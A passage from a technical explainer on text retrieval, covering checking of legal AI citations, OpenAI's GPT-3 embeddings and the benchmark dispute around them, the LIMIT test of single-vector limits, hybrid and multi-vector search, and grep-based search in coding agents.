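Magesh and colleagues write that lawyers must verify every statement and citation to meet their professional duties, but that doing so takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. They quote one law firm's assessment that checking "makes any efficiency gains difficult to measure", but they did not measure how long checking takes.

Spot checks are a poor compromise. If a brief draws on ten answers from a tool that hallucinates in 17% of its answers, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer contains an error is 84% (1 − 0.83¹⁰). With a hallucination rate of 2%, the chance would still be 18%. A lawyer who checks half the answers will miss any error in the other half. One false quotation is enough to bring a judge's order.

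Full checking takes less extra work than the dilemma suggests, however, because lawyers had to read cases before AI as well. If an answer cites six decisions and each takes ten minutes to read, checking them takes an hour. A lawyer who had found the same six by keyword search would have spent the same hour reading them, so the tool saves the time needed to find them. Any decision that turns out to be irrelevant wastes ten minutes. Only lawyers who hoped to skip the reading lose the saving they expected. Magesh and colleagues likewise recommend the tools as the first step of research, and think that search by meaning may be valuable whatever the model then writes about the results.

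People without a lawyer, who account for most of the American entries in Charlotin's database, are in a worse position. They can use Citation Lookup to check that a case exists, but they may not be able to afford a citator. Many also lack the training to tell the court's ruling from the losing side's argument when they read a decision.

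## OpenAI's GPT-3 embeddings and the test that small models won

When asked about a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI retrieved an unrelated case, probably because the two had similar embeddings. OpenAI began selling embeddings to developers on 25 January 2022. They came from GPT-3 models, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022) reported that the embeddings beat the top models on three standard benchmarks.

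Days later Nils Reimers, who had written a rival open library, Sentence Transformers, published his own test on 20 datasets. In it, OpenAI's largest model for measuring similarity did worse than an open model with 22 million parameters, about one eight-thousandth of its size. Both sets of results can be right, because the two sides emphasised different uses of embeddings.

### How a language model becomes an embedding model

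GPT-3 computes a long list of numbers for each token in a text. Each list depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's list reflects the whole text. In *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI added an end marker to every text and used the network's final list for that marker as the embedding. The embedding had 1,024 numbers in the smallest model and 12,288 in the largest.

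In an ordinary language model, that list makes a poor embedding because training shapes it to predict the next token. "I left my keys in the" and "The mechanic repaired the" are both likely to continue with "car", so their last lists are probably similar in some ways even though the sentences are unrelated. A question and its answer are related but may continue quite differently, so their lists may differ. Training doesn't compare two texts or reward the model for summarizing a text in one place.

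Muennighoff (2022) found in *SGPT* that, without further training, GPT-type models did much worse on similarity tests than older BERT-type models, in which each token can draw on the words on both sides of it. After the same extra training on the same data, a GPT-type model with 125 million parameters nearly matched a BERT-type model of similar size.

The extra training is called contrastive. OpenAI collected pairs of neighbouring passages from the internet and trained the model to give the two halves of a pair similar embeddings. It measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings x and y:

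sim(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x · y is the dot product (multiply the lists number by number and add up the results), and |x| and |y| are the lengths of the two embeddings. The result lies between −1 and 1. The model processes many pairs at once, in a batch. For each text xᵢ it has to pick out the partner yᵢ from all the partners in the batch, and the loss, or penalty, is

lossᵢ = −log [ exp(c · sim(xᵢ, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(c · sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)) ]

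where c is a scaling factor and the sum covers every partner in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right partner, so this is the same −log p penalty that GPT-3 received for each token, with texts in place of tokens. OpenAI also calculated the loss in the other direction, with each y choosing among the x's, and averaged the two.

An example with three texts and embeddings of two numbers shows the effect. The first text is a question, the second is its partner, and the third comes from another pair. Each embedding has length 1, and c is 20, the value Muennighoff used.

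| Text | Embedding before | Similarity to question | Embedding after | Similarity to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I clean the filter? | (0.8, 0.6) | – | (0.8, 0.6) | – |
| Rinse the strainer under the tap. | (0, 1) | 0.60 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Coffee filters come in boxes of 80. | (1, 0) | 0.80 | (1, 0) | 0.80 |

Before training, the question is closer to the coffee filters, with which it shares a word. The probability of the right partner is 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%, and the loss is 4.0. Afterwards the probability is 96% and the loss 0.04. (Real training would move all three embeddings.)

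The other texts in a batch serve as wrong answers, so nobody has to label any. A larger batch makes the task harder because it is more likely to contain a wrong text that looks right. OpenAI's smallest model scored 71.4 on a search test when it trained with 1,536 pairs per batch and 84.7 with 12,288. But a batch of web pages will hardly ever include the error-code pages of two similar dishwashers, such as the D300 and the D310, so this training gives a model little practice at telling them apart.

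### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI's clearest success was in linear classification, where a simple classifier learns from labelled examples to sort texts by their embeddings, for instance into favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Its largest model averaged 91.8% over seven such tasks, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier model.

For search, the company used 11 tests from BEIR, a collection that checks how well a system searches material it was not trained on. OpenAI first trained its models further on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with relevant passages. The scores run from 0 to 100 and reward a system for placing relevant documents high among its first ten results:

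| Method | BEIR average |
|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 47.6 |
| OpenAI, 300 million parameters | 49.0 |
| Contriever, the best earlier embedding model | 50.2 |
| OpenAI, 6 billion parameters | 50.9 |
| SPLADE v2 | 52.7 |
| OpenAI, 175 billion parameters | 52.8 |

Making the model nearly 600 times as large therefore added 3.8 points. Without the MS MARCO training, the three smaller models all scored below keyword search. Even with that training, the largest model scored below keyword search on three of the 11 tests. One was Quora, which tests finding duplicates of a question, where the model scored 63.8 and keyword search 78.9. But on questions about finance the model scored 51.2, more than twice as much as keyword search.

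Reimers pointed to the last two rows of this comparison, where OpenAI's model led SPLADE v2 by 0.1 points. SPLADE v2 is a far smaller open model that represents each text as a list of numbers, one for each token in its vocabulary and most of them zero. Reimers estimated that encoding one corpus would cost $1,000,000 with OpenAI's model and $3 with an open one. The first figure is a price and the second presumably covers only computing time, but profit and salaries don't explain a ratio of more than 300,000.

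Neelakantan and colleagues had presented their method as economical because it computes a single embedding per document in advance and needs no second model to re-rank the results. The method is economical in processing documents, but each new query still has to pass through a model with 175 billion parameters.

### Results by task, and OpenAI's reply

Reimers was not a neutral tester, since OpenAI was charging for something his library gave away. By October 2022 he was working at Cohere, a company that sells embeddings. He was also a co-author of the benchmark that became the standard comparison, which Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *MTEB*. It covers 58 datasets and eight kinds of task, and its code is public, so others can repeat the measurements. Among OpenAI's similarity models it scored only Ada, the smallest, with about 300 million parameters. MiniLM-L6 is a 22-million-parameter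 model from Reimers's library:

| Task | OpenAI's Ada | MiniLM-L6 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 70.4 | 63.1 |
| Clustering (sorting texts into groups) | 37.5 | 42.4 |
| Recognising duplicates and paraphrases | 76.9 | 82.4 |
| Reranking (putting relevant texts first) | 49.0 | 58.0 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 78.6 | 78.9 |

Ada's clear win in classification is consistent with OpenAI's claim, and its losses elsewhere are consistent with Reimers's. The table cannot confirm his result for the 175-billion-parameter model, which few outsiders could afford to check. In one of his tables, Muennighoff left most of the scores blank for Curie, the second-largest model, and invited readers to pay about $300 for the run.

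Neelakantan, lead author of OpenAI's paper, answered some of the criticism in comments that Kilcher (2022) posted with the video *OpenAI Embeddings (and Controversy?!)*. He said that developers could reproduce the disputed finance scores with OpenAI's API and code he had shared. He also said that the paper omitted six BEIR datasets because they were not readily available, and that the SPLADE v2 paper omitted the same ones. These are good answers about the search results, but they do not address the similarity models.

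In OpenAI's paper, the largest model scored below an earlier method on a standard set of similarity tests, in which people had rated how alike two sentences were. It scored 71.1 against 79.8, and 80.3 against 83.6 after both had trained on labelled sentence pairs. Longer training improved search and classification but lowered these scores. Neelakantan and colleagues suggested that the tasks conflict, because a sentence and its negation may both be relevant to a search without being similar. They also doubted that similarity was well defined, asking whether "Jack loves Jill" is similar to "Mary loves chocolates". They gave priority to search and classification, which have clearer uses.

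That was a reasonable choice for a research project, but it is a weaker defence of a product that OpenAI named "text similarity" and recommended for clustering. Ada scored nearly five points lower than MiniLM-L6 on clustering.

Some customers did get better results from OpenAI. Viable's *Why we chose GPT-3 embeddings for the clustering behind our feedback reports* (2022) compared Curie with a model from Reimers's library, less than a tenth of Curie's size, on app reviews that Viable's staff had grouped by hand. Curie's groups matched the staff's more closely, scoring 0.956 against 0.879, where 1 is perfect agreement. Viable had built its whole product on GPT-3, and the sample was small, but the reviews were the kind of text it had to sort. FineTune Learning, which matches textbook passages to learning objectives, told OpenAI that the right match was among the first five results 89.1% of the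 time with OpenAI's embeddings, compared with 64.5% for an older open model.

In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI Announces Text and Code Embeddings in the OpenAI API*, one developer called Reimers's claims "just too silly". Another replied that they were well grounded, especially on cost. The second developer sensibly added that standard benchmarks may not predict results on a company's own data, so every developer should have a private test.

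OpenAI had already lost its narrow lead in search in February 2022, when Muennighoff released a free model with 5.8 billion parameters that scored 54.5 on the same 11 BEIR tests. He suspected that OpenAI had lost points by using only the last token's vector. His model used a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, with more weight on later tokens.

### Fewer numbers per text

Developers also had to store the embeddings and compare each query with them. Computers commonly use four bytes for each number, so a million texts at 12,288 dimensions take up

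1,000,000 × 12,288 × 4 bytes = 49 GB

before any text is stored. The dishwasher company would hardly notice, since its forty manuals make about 3,600 passages of 300 tokens, or 175 MB of embeddings. A company with 100 million passages would need 4.9 terabytes, preferably in fast memory.

In December 2022 OpenAI replaced five of its models with one, text-embedding-ada-002. According to OpenAI's *New and improved embedding model* (2022), it scored 53.3 on BEIR, half a point more than the old Davinci search model, and cost 99.8% less. The new embeddings had 1,536 dimensions, so a million of them needed 6.1 GB. The model also accepted texts of up to 8,192 tokens, four times the previous limit. It did not beat the old Davinci similarity model at linear classification, and OpenAI advised developers who needed classification to try both.

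Having one model also meant developers no longer had to choose between similarity and search models, which was easy to get wrong. On Quora's duplicate questions, Muennighoff measured 82.2 for the small Ada similarity model and 63.8 for OpenAI's largest search model. A developer who treated finding duplicates as a search task and paid for the largest model would have got much worse results.

OpenAI's next models, released in January 2024, let developers shorten an embedding by deleting numbers from the end. This is risky with an ordinary embedding, where useful information may be anywhere in the list, but the newer models were trained to put the most useful information first. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google used the same technique, Matryoshka representation learning, for its own small model. During training, the software calculates the loss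 for all 768 numbers and also for the first 512, 256 and 128. The first 128 numbers therefore have to work as an embedding on their own, and the later ones add detail. After deleting numbers, the developer rescales the shortened vector to length 1.

OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, its guide for developers, gives MTEB scores and the number of 800-token pages that a dollar pays for. The storage figures follow from the dimensions:

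| Model | Dimensions | Storage for a million texts | MTEB score | Pages per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 1,536 | 6.1 GB | 61.0 | 12,500 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 6.1 GB | 62.3 | 62,500 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 3,072 | 12.3 GB | 64.6 | 9,615 |
| text-embedding-3-large, shortened | 256 | 1.0 GB | above 61.0 | 9,615 |

The embeddings in the last row take up a sixth of the storage of ada-002's and still score higher. Embedding all forty dishwasher manuals with the small model costs about two cents, so a company of that size no longer needs to worry about the price of embeddings, only their accuracy.

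### Training a small model on one's own data

The choice of training pairs affects an embedding model about as much as its size does. In OpenAI's results, the 300-million-parameter model with MS MARCO training scored 49.0 on BEIR, while the 6-billion-parameter model without it scored 44.2. MTEB includes a cleaner comparison between GTR-XXL and ST5-XXL, which start from the same network and differ only in the data used for further training. GTR, trained on search queries, scored 48.5 on search and 78.4 on sentence similarity, while ST5, trained on sentence pairs, scored 42.2 and 82.6.

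A company can use this by fine-tuning an open model, which means continuing its contrastive training on the company's own texts. The dishwasher company would collect past customer questions and match each with the page that answers it. To each pair it would add a "hard negative", a page that looks right but is wrong, such as the D300's page on E14 for a question about the D310. The loss stays the same, with the hard negatives as extra terms in the sum, so the model now trains on examples that were missing from the web pages. The company would then embed all its passages again, because embeddings from the old and new versions of the model are not comparable.

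Fine-tuning need not be expensive. Muennighoff adjusted only about 700,000 of his model's 5.8 billion parameters. Finding enough good pairs is harder, particularly for a new product with no past questions. The company should also keep some questions out of the training to test the model, since it can improve on the examples it was trained on and get worse on others. It should try simple remedies first. If the customer has typed "D310", a filter that excludes every other manual is cheaper and more reliable than any training. Fine-tuning is more useful for differences in vocabulary, such as when customers write "soap drawer" and the manual has "detergent dispenser". But it cannot remove the limit on what one embedding per document can represent, which the LIMIT test measures.

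### The leading models in 2026

By mid-2026 OpenAI had not replaced its 2024 embedding models, which have a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, and other companies had overtaken it. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls MTEB the de facto reference leaderboard for text embeddings. In the ranking that *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) recorded, Alibaba's open Qwen3-Embedding-8B was fourth, Google's API-only Gemini Embedding 001 was fifth, and a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters was 17th.

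NVIDIA's open Nemotron models led RTEB, a separate search leaderboard, on 30 November 2026, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026). The models have 8 billion and 1 billion parameters, and they come with licences that permit commercial use and instructions for adapting them to a company's own subject. Cohere also advertises state-of-the-art retrieval in *Embed 5*.

Many of the newest models embed images as well as text, so developers can search scanned pages or diagrams directly. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) lists Google, Amazon and ByteDance as the leading sellers of such models through APIs, and Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA as leading publishers of open ones.

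OpenAI's basic method from 2022 has lasted better than its models. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a language model with further training, and it still uses the last token's list of numbers as the embedding. EmbeddingGemma 2 also starts from a language model, but Google changed the network so that each token can draw on the whole text, and the model averages the lists of all the tokens. Google then trained it partly to copy the embeddings of the much larger Gemini Embedding 2. The text part of EmbeddingGemma 2 has 271 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest model OpenAI offered in January 2022.

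## The LIMIT test: what one embedding per document cannot represent

Embedding models improved after 2022 largely through better training data and larger networks. In August 2025, Weller, Boratko and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University argued in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that neither can remove one limit. If a system stores one embedding per document and ranks documents by their dot product with the query's embedding, the number of dimensions restricts which sets of documents can rank highest. They supported the argument with LIMIT, a test with very simple questions. Leading embedding models found fewer than a fifth of the right documents, even in their first 100 results. Later researchers confirmed the poor scores but mostly rejected the dimension limit as the explanation.

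### Three documents on a line

Suppose an embedding had only one dimension. Documents A, B and C get the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and every query is also a single number. A positive query ranks them C, B, A, and a negative one ranks them A, B, C. The top two are always either B and C or A and B, so no query can return A and C without B. Other numbers don't help, because one of the three documents will always be in the middle.

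With two dimensions, the problem disappears. Place the documents at equal distances around a circle and let each query point midway between the two documents it should find:

| Right documents | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| B and C | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The general result concerns a relevance matrix, a table with a row for each query and a column for each document. It has +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it is not. The scores form a second matrix of the same shape. The rank of that matrix is the smallest number of dimensions whose dot products can produce those exact scores. A search system doesn't need exact scores, only positive ones for relevant documents and negative ones for the rest. The sign-rank of the relevance matrix is therefore the lowest rank of any matrix with the same pattern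 of signs. Weller and colleagues showed that

sign-rank − 1 ≤ dimensions needed ≤ sign-rank

The scores in the table have the right signs. Their matrix has rank 2 because each row adds up to zero, so the third column follows from the other two. No matrix of rank 1 has these signs, so the sign-rank is 2. The task therefore needs one or two dimensions, and placing the documents on a line has already shown that one is not enough.

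Relevance matrices can have arbitrarily high sign-rank, so for any fixed number of dimensions, there are search tasks that single embeddings cannot perform perfectly. The theorem does not identify those tasks in advance, and it does not cover systems that are allowed a few mistakes.

### Adjusting the vectors directly

Sign-rank is hard to calculate, so the team also ran an experiment. It gave each document a random vector and every possible pair of documents its own query vector, then fitted all the vectors directly to the test with the contrastive loss used to train embedding models. There was no text to interpret. The team added documents until the fitted vectors could no longer retrieve the correct pair for every query.

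In the experiment, embeddings with 4 dimensions failed at 10 documents, those with 12 dimensions at 47 documents, and those with 45 dimensions at 626. A cubic curve fits these results closely. Extended to the size of real embeddings, the curve predicts failure at about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. These predictions are speculative, since the largest embedding in the experiment had 45 dimensions.

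### Who likes quokkas?

Each of LIMIT's 50,000 documents lists just under 50 things that an invented person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one thing, such as "Who likes Quokkas?", and has exactly two correct documents. The correct documents all come from the same 46, which can form 1,035 pairs, and the queries use nearly all of these pairs. A smaller version of the test contains only these 46 documents.

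The table gives recall at 2 and at 100, which is the share of the right documents that appear among the first 2 or 100 results:

| Method | Dimensions | Recall at 2 | Recall at 100 | Recall at 2, small version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 2.4% | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% |
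| GTE-ModernColBERT | 128 per token | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | – | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The first four methods use one embedding per document, while GTE-ModernColBERT keeps one for each token. Weller and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model with a long context window, all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in a single prompt, and it answered every query correctly. The full collection would be about five million tokens, too many for a context window of one million.

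Keyword search did well because the queries repeat the documents' exact words. When the researchers replaced the listed items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", keyword search's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3's fell by 39%. Keyword search then did worse than most of the embedding models.

A developer could not have predicted these results from the usual benchmarks. Qwen3 had the highest BEIR score of the six single-embedding models in the study but the second-lowest recall at 100 on LIMIT. Promptriever, the best of them on LIMIT, had the second-lowest BEIR score.

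### Five dimensions are enough in theory

Weller and colleagues blamed the scores mainly on the number of dimensions. Several groups objected in 2026, citing older mathematics. If no query has more than k relevant documents, the sign-rank is at most 2k + 1, regardless of the collection's size. LIMIT has two relevant documents per query, so five dimensions are enough to represent which documents are relevant to each query.

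Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, give a short proof. Number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give document j the embedding (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). If documents 3 and 7 are the right ones, take the polynomial

G(x) = −(x − 2.5)(x − 3.5)(x − 6.5)(x − 7.5)

Multiplying out G gives five coefficients, which serve as the query's embedding. Its dot product with document j's embedding is G(j), which is about 3.9 for documents 3 and 7 and negative for all the others.

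This is a proof and not a practical design, because for document 50,000 the last number is 6.25 × 10¹⁸. In the revised version of their paper, Weller and colleagues accept the 2k + 1 result but point out that such constructions generally need unlimited precision. Their new bound requires a margin m. With all vectors at length 1, relevant documents must score at least m and irrelevant ones at most −m. If every possible set of k documents out of n must be retrievable, then

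dimensions ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. For 50,000 documents and a margin of 0.05, this gives at least 7 dimensions for all pairs and 236 for all sets of 100. The limit could therefore matter when queries have many relevant documents, but it does not explain why models with thousands of dimensions fail on pairs.

Bangachev, Bresler and two colleagues at MIT then proved, in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026), that the number of dimensions needed for the largest possible margin grows in proportion to k × log(n/k). Doubling the collection therefore adds only a roughly fixed number of dimensions.

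They also repeated the experiment that adjusts vectors directly, using a different loss. The contrastive loss scores the right document against the others, whereas the sigmoid loss treats each query-document combination as a separate yes-or-no question. With the sigmoid loss, about five dimensions were enough for pairs of documents, almost regardless of the total number of documents. The cubic curve therefore reflects the training method more than the geometry. It still matters to developers because text embedding models almost always use the contrastive loss, which has worked better in practice.

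Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, likewise found that the dimension needed depends on k, not on the size of the collection. They fitted simple embeddings to LIMIT itself and beat the published scores of the single-embedding models.

More dimensions improve retrieval on real data, up to a point. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a study of product search, shortened 384-dimensional embeddings and measured recall at 100. Recall stopped improving at 32 dimensions for the easiest queries, while the hardest needed 256.

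### Why the models fail anyway

A simple model shows how well embeddings can separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Suppose each thing a person can like has its own random direction, and a document's embedding is the sum of the directions of the 48 things it mentions, scaled to length 1. The similarity between the document and a query about one of those things would be about 1/√48, or 0.14. Documents that do not mention it would score around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

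With 256 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.063, and about 500 of the 50,000 documents would outscore a typical right one by chance. With 4,096 dimensions, it falls to 0.016 and almost none would. Qwen3 has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for this scheme, but 95% of the right documents were missing from its first 100 results. Its training did not produce anything as effective as this scheme.

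Archish S and colleagues suggest that embedding models have rarely been trained on documents that list dozens of unrelated things. If so, training on similar documents should help, but the evidence conflicts. Weller and colleagues trained one model on examples where the things people liked were different from those in the test, and its recall at 10 never rose above 2.8%. Archish S and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on some of LIMIT's queries, and its recall at 10 on the rest rose from about 1% to 40%.

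Part of that gain probably comes from a shortcut. The training and test queries draw on the same 46 documents, and a model that learned only to rank those 46 first would have a recall of 22% at 10 results and 100% at 50. The trained model scored 40% and 100%. Training on queries that named two things raised recall at 10 to 57%, so the model can learn some real matching.

The training also made the model worse at ordinary search. On MS MARCO, a collection of web queries, its recall at 100 fell from 63% to 38%. After similar training, GTE-ModernColBERT reached 100% on LIMIT's test queries, and its MS MARCO score fell only from 83% to 82%.

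### How often real questions need such combinations

A customer who asks about an error code on the D310 dishwasher needs one page, but one who asks which dishwashers have both a child lock and a delayed start needs a set of manuals that may have little else in common. LIMIT consists entirely of queries of the second kind, and the sets of documents they need overlap.

Weller and colleagues measured how much the queries in a collection share relevant documents by adding up each query's overlap with all the others. The average was 28 for LIMIT and below 0.6 for four established test collections. LIMIT is a stress test, so a developer shouldn't expect recall as low as 3% on customers' questions. Weller and colleagues argue that benchmarks contain few of the queries users could write, since users can join any two subjects with "and". The collection with the most overlap after LIMIT was one with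 detailed search instructions, which supports their concern. A company can find out whether the problem affects its own product by checking how many of its customers' questions need several documents at once.

*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (October 2026) suggests that search often fails for another reason, even on ordinary collections. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known answers to calculate the best query vector they could find for each question. They then compared it with the vector from the query encoder, the network that turns a question into an embedding. For a question with *n* relevant documents, they counted how many of those documents were in the top *n* results.

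On 17 of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, the calculated vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents. The query encoder of Qwen3-Embedding-4B retrieved more than half of them on only two datasets, or three after fine-tuning. On BRIGHT, a group of 12 datasets whose questions require reasoning, the fine-tuned model retrieved 98% of the relevant documents for its training questions but only 25% for new ones.

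The 95% is a generous upper bound, because with hundreds of dimensions and only a few relevant documents, a program given the answers can often find a vector that singles out those documents, even if nothing in the question points to it. The fine-tuning was also limited to between 53 and 135 training questions per BRIGHT dataset. Still, the result shows that adding dimensions would do little for most of these datasets.

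Wikum and colleagues also proved that some query encoders are hard to learn. In a task they constructed, a small network could produce perfect query embeddings, but a training method that uses only averages over the data would need exponentially many averages to beat chance. They concede that the task is contrived, so the proof doesn't establish why real encoders fail.

### Keyword search and re-ranking

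Developers usually keep their embeddings and add other methods. The simplest addition is keyword search, which tends to fail on different questions than embeddings do. In the tests by Wikum and colleagues, keyword search found 92% of the right documents on LIMIT, while Qwen3-Embedding-4B found 1.5%. On questions about finance, the embeddings found 45% and keyword search found 15%.

A combined system runs both searches and merges the lists. A common formula gives each document 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. Suppose the manuals bot's embedding search ranks the D300 page first and the D310 page fourth, while keyword search ranks the D310 page first and the D300 page eighth. The D310 page gets 1/61 + 1/64 = 0.0320 points and the D300 page gets 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311, so the right page is ranked first. Keyword search needs a second index but no neural network, so it adds little to the computing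 bill. However, the developers have to maintain two systems, and a bad list can push a good result down.

Developers often then add a re-ranker, a model that reads the question and one candidate document together and scores the match. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, explain that such a model can account for negation and exact terms, which a single embedding often loses. But it cannot compute anything about a document before the question arrives, so developers use it only on the best candidates from a faster search. For 100 passages of 300 tokens and a 20-token question, the re-ranker processes 32,000 tokens, compared with 1,200 for the manuals bot's whole prompt and answer. Re-rankers can be much smaller than the model that writes the answer, which reduces the difference in price, but the customer still has to wait for them.

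A re-ranker can't recover a document that the first search missed. On LIMIT, a perfect re-ranker that received Promptriever's first 100 results would find 19% of the right documents. With the first 100 from keyword search, it would find 94%.

### Several vectors per document

ColBERT, the design behind GTE-ModernColBERT, stores a vector for every token. For each token in the query, the software finds the most similar token in the document, then adds up these similarities. A single vector therefore doesn't have to represent everything in a document about 48 things.

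Without extra training, GTE-ModernColBERT's recall at 2 on LIMIT ranged from 23% to 53% across studies. Most of its errors seem to come from items with similar names, such as "iced tea" and "black tea". When Archish S and colleagues replaced these items with dissimilar single-token nouns, its recall at 2 rose from 27% to 97%. The same change raised a small Qwen3 model's recall only from 1% to 2%.

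A single longer vector cannot always replace several vectors. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier work had left open whether a single vector with as many numbers in total could work as well. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) then constructed search tasks for which a single embedding must grow exponentially in size, while sets of vectors grow far more slowly. On their benchmark, ANDOR, fine-tuning barely helped models with one embedding per document but substantially improved those with several.

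The main drawback is storage. A 300-token passage with 128 numbers per token requires 38,400 numbers, compared with 1,024 for a typical single embedding. At four bytes per number, the dishwasher company's 3,600 passages would need about 550 MB instead of 15 MB, which is not a problem. But 100 million passages would need about 15 TB instead of 0.4 TB. According to Shah and colleagues, a later version, ColBERTv2, compresses the vectors to about the same size as single embeddings.

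A model that does better than others on LIMIT can still do worse on other tasks. In the tests by Wikum and colleagues, GTE-ModernColBERT found 21% of the duplicates of a question on Quora without fine-tuning, while Qwen3-Embedding-4B found 77%. Qwen3's greater size may explain part of this gap.

### Labelling passages with their context

A passage can also lose information before the system computes its embedding. When developers split a manual into passages, the one about E14 may no longer contain the model number, so neither embeddings nor keyword search can identify whether it covers the D310 or the D300.

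Adding the manual's title to every passage solves this with little computation. Shah and colleagues warn that longer shared text, such as a summary, can dominate the passages and make their embeddings too similar. Contextual Retrieval, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, instead adds an explanation specific to each passage. For the dishwasher, the explanation might be "This passage explains error E14 on the D310, which means water in the base."

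Most of the cost arises when the company prepares its documents. If a language model reads a whole manual of about 27,000 tokens before labelling each of its 90 passages, forty such manuals require about 97 million tokens of input. Reusing the stored intermediate results for a manual avoids most of the repeated computation. The company pays again only when a manual changes, although the labels also make each retrieved passage slightly longer. A wrong label would distort the search results for every later question about that passage.

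For the manuals bot, it makes sense to add titles and keyword search first, since its typical mistake is to confuse two model numbers. A re-ranker is worth the added delay if the right page is usually among the candidates but not at the top. Several vectors per passage would make more sense for a shop whose customers search by combinations of features.

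## Coding and document agents: text search against embedding search

The manuals bot searches once for each question, so it cannot recover if that search misses the right page. An agent, a model that works in a loop and calls tools until it has finished a task, can look at poor results and search again. In 2025 and 2026 this led several makers of coding agents to give up embeddings or rely on them less. Their agents instead search the files for exact strings, usually with grep, a program that prints every line containing a given string. In experiments from May 2026, grep generally beat embedding search on questions about past conversations, but in August embedding search clearly beat a grep-based design on questions about code.

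### Why coding agents dropped the index

Early versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept an embedding database on the user's computer. According to Boris Cherny of Anthropic, repeated text search was simpler and worked better. Kuba Rogut, whose employer sells a search database, cited this account in a 2026 talk at AI Engineer Europe. According to *why i stopped using rag for coding agents and you should too* (2025), an engineer at Cline, which makes another coding agent, had built RAG systems for years but became the company's "number one advocate against using RAG".

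Grep works well on code because programmers refer to a function by the same exact name everywhere. An embedding index cuts files into passages, which can split a function in two, and it goes out of date when someone edits a file, whereas grep reads the current files. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) uses the term "direct corpus interaction" for letting an agent search, open and filter the files itself. A conventional search system shows the agent only a ranked list of extracts.

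Not every company has replaced embedding search with text search. In the Cursor forum thread *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, a user asked why the agent ran only text searches on a fully indexed project. Cursor's support replied that the agent now relied mainly on grep and reading files. But Cursor's documentation page *Semantic & agentic search* still recommends using grep and semantic search together, and reports 12.5% higher accuracy from the combination than from grep alone. GitHub trained a new embedding model for its assistant Copilot, including Copilot's agent mode.

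### One question, searched both ways

Cursor's documentation gives the example of a programmer who asks, "Where do we handle authentication?" The answer is in a file named session.ts, which never contains the word "authentication". Suppose that the instructions and the question take 2,000 tokens, that each file has 3,000, and that an embedding search returns ten passages of 500 tokens. The two agents might then proceed as follows:

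| Model call | With embeddings | Input tokens | With grep | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the question | 2,000 | Searches for "authentication" and gets 500 tokens of notes | 2,000 |
| 2 | Opens session.ts | 7,000 | Searches for "login" or "session" and gets 4,000 tokens of lines | 2,500 |
| 3 | Answers | 10,000 | Opens the login page's code | 6,500 |
| 4 | – | – | Follows a reference and opens session.ts | 9,500 |
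| 5 | – | – | Answers | 12,500 |
| Total | 2 tool calls | 19,000 | 4 tool calls | 33,000 |

The totals are high because each new call includes everything found so far, so a useless result from the first search adds to the cost of every later call.

Grep uses fewer input tokens when the programmer asks about a name that appears in the code, such as "PaymentFailedError". One search returns perhaps 100 tokens of matching lines, the agent opens the file, and the three model calls use 9,200 input tokens in total. The embedding agent would still need about 19,000.

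### Exact words and paraphrased ideas

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions from LongMemEval, which tests what an assistant can find in a user's past conversations. Each question came with 39 to 66 chat sessions, most of them irrelevant. The study tested ten combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the agent's loop, writes its instructions and passes it the search results. When the harness put the results directly into the prompt, grep beat embedding search in all ten combinations, by 2 to 23 percentage points.

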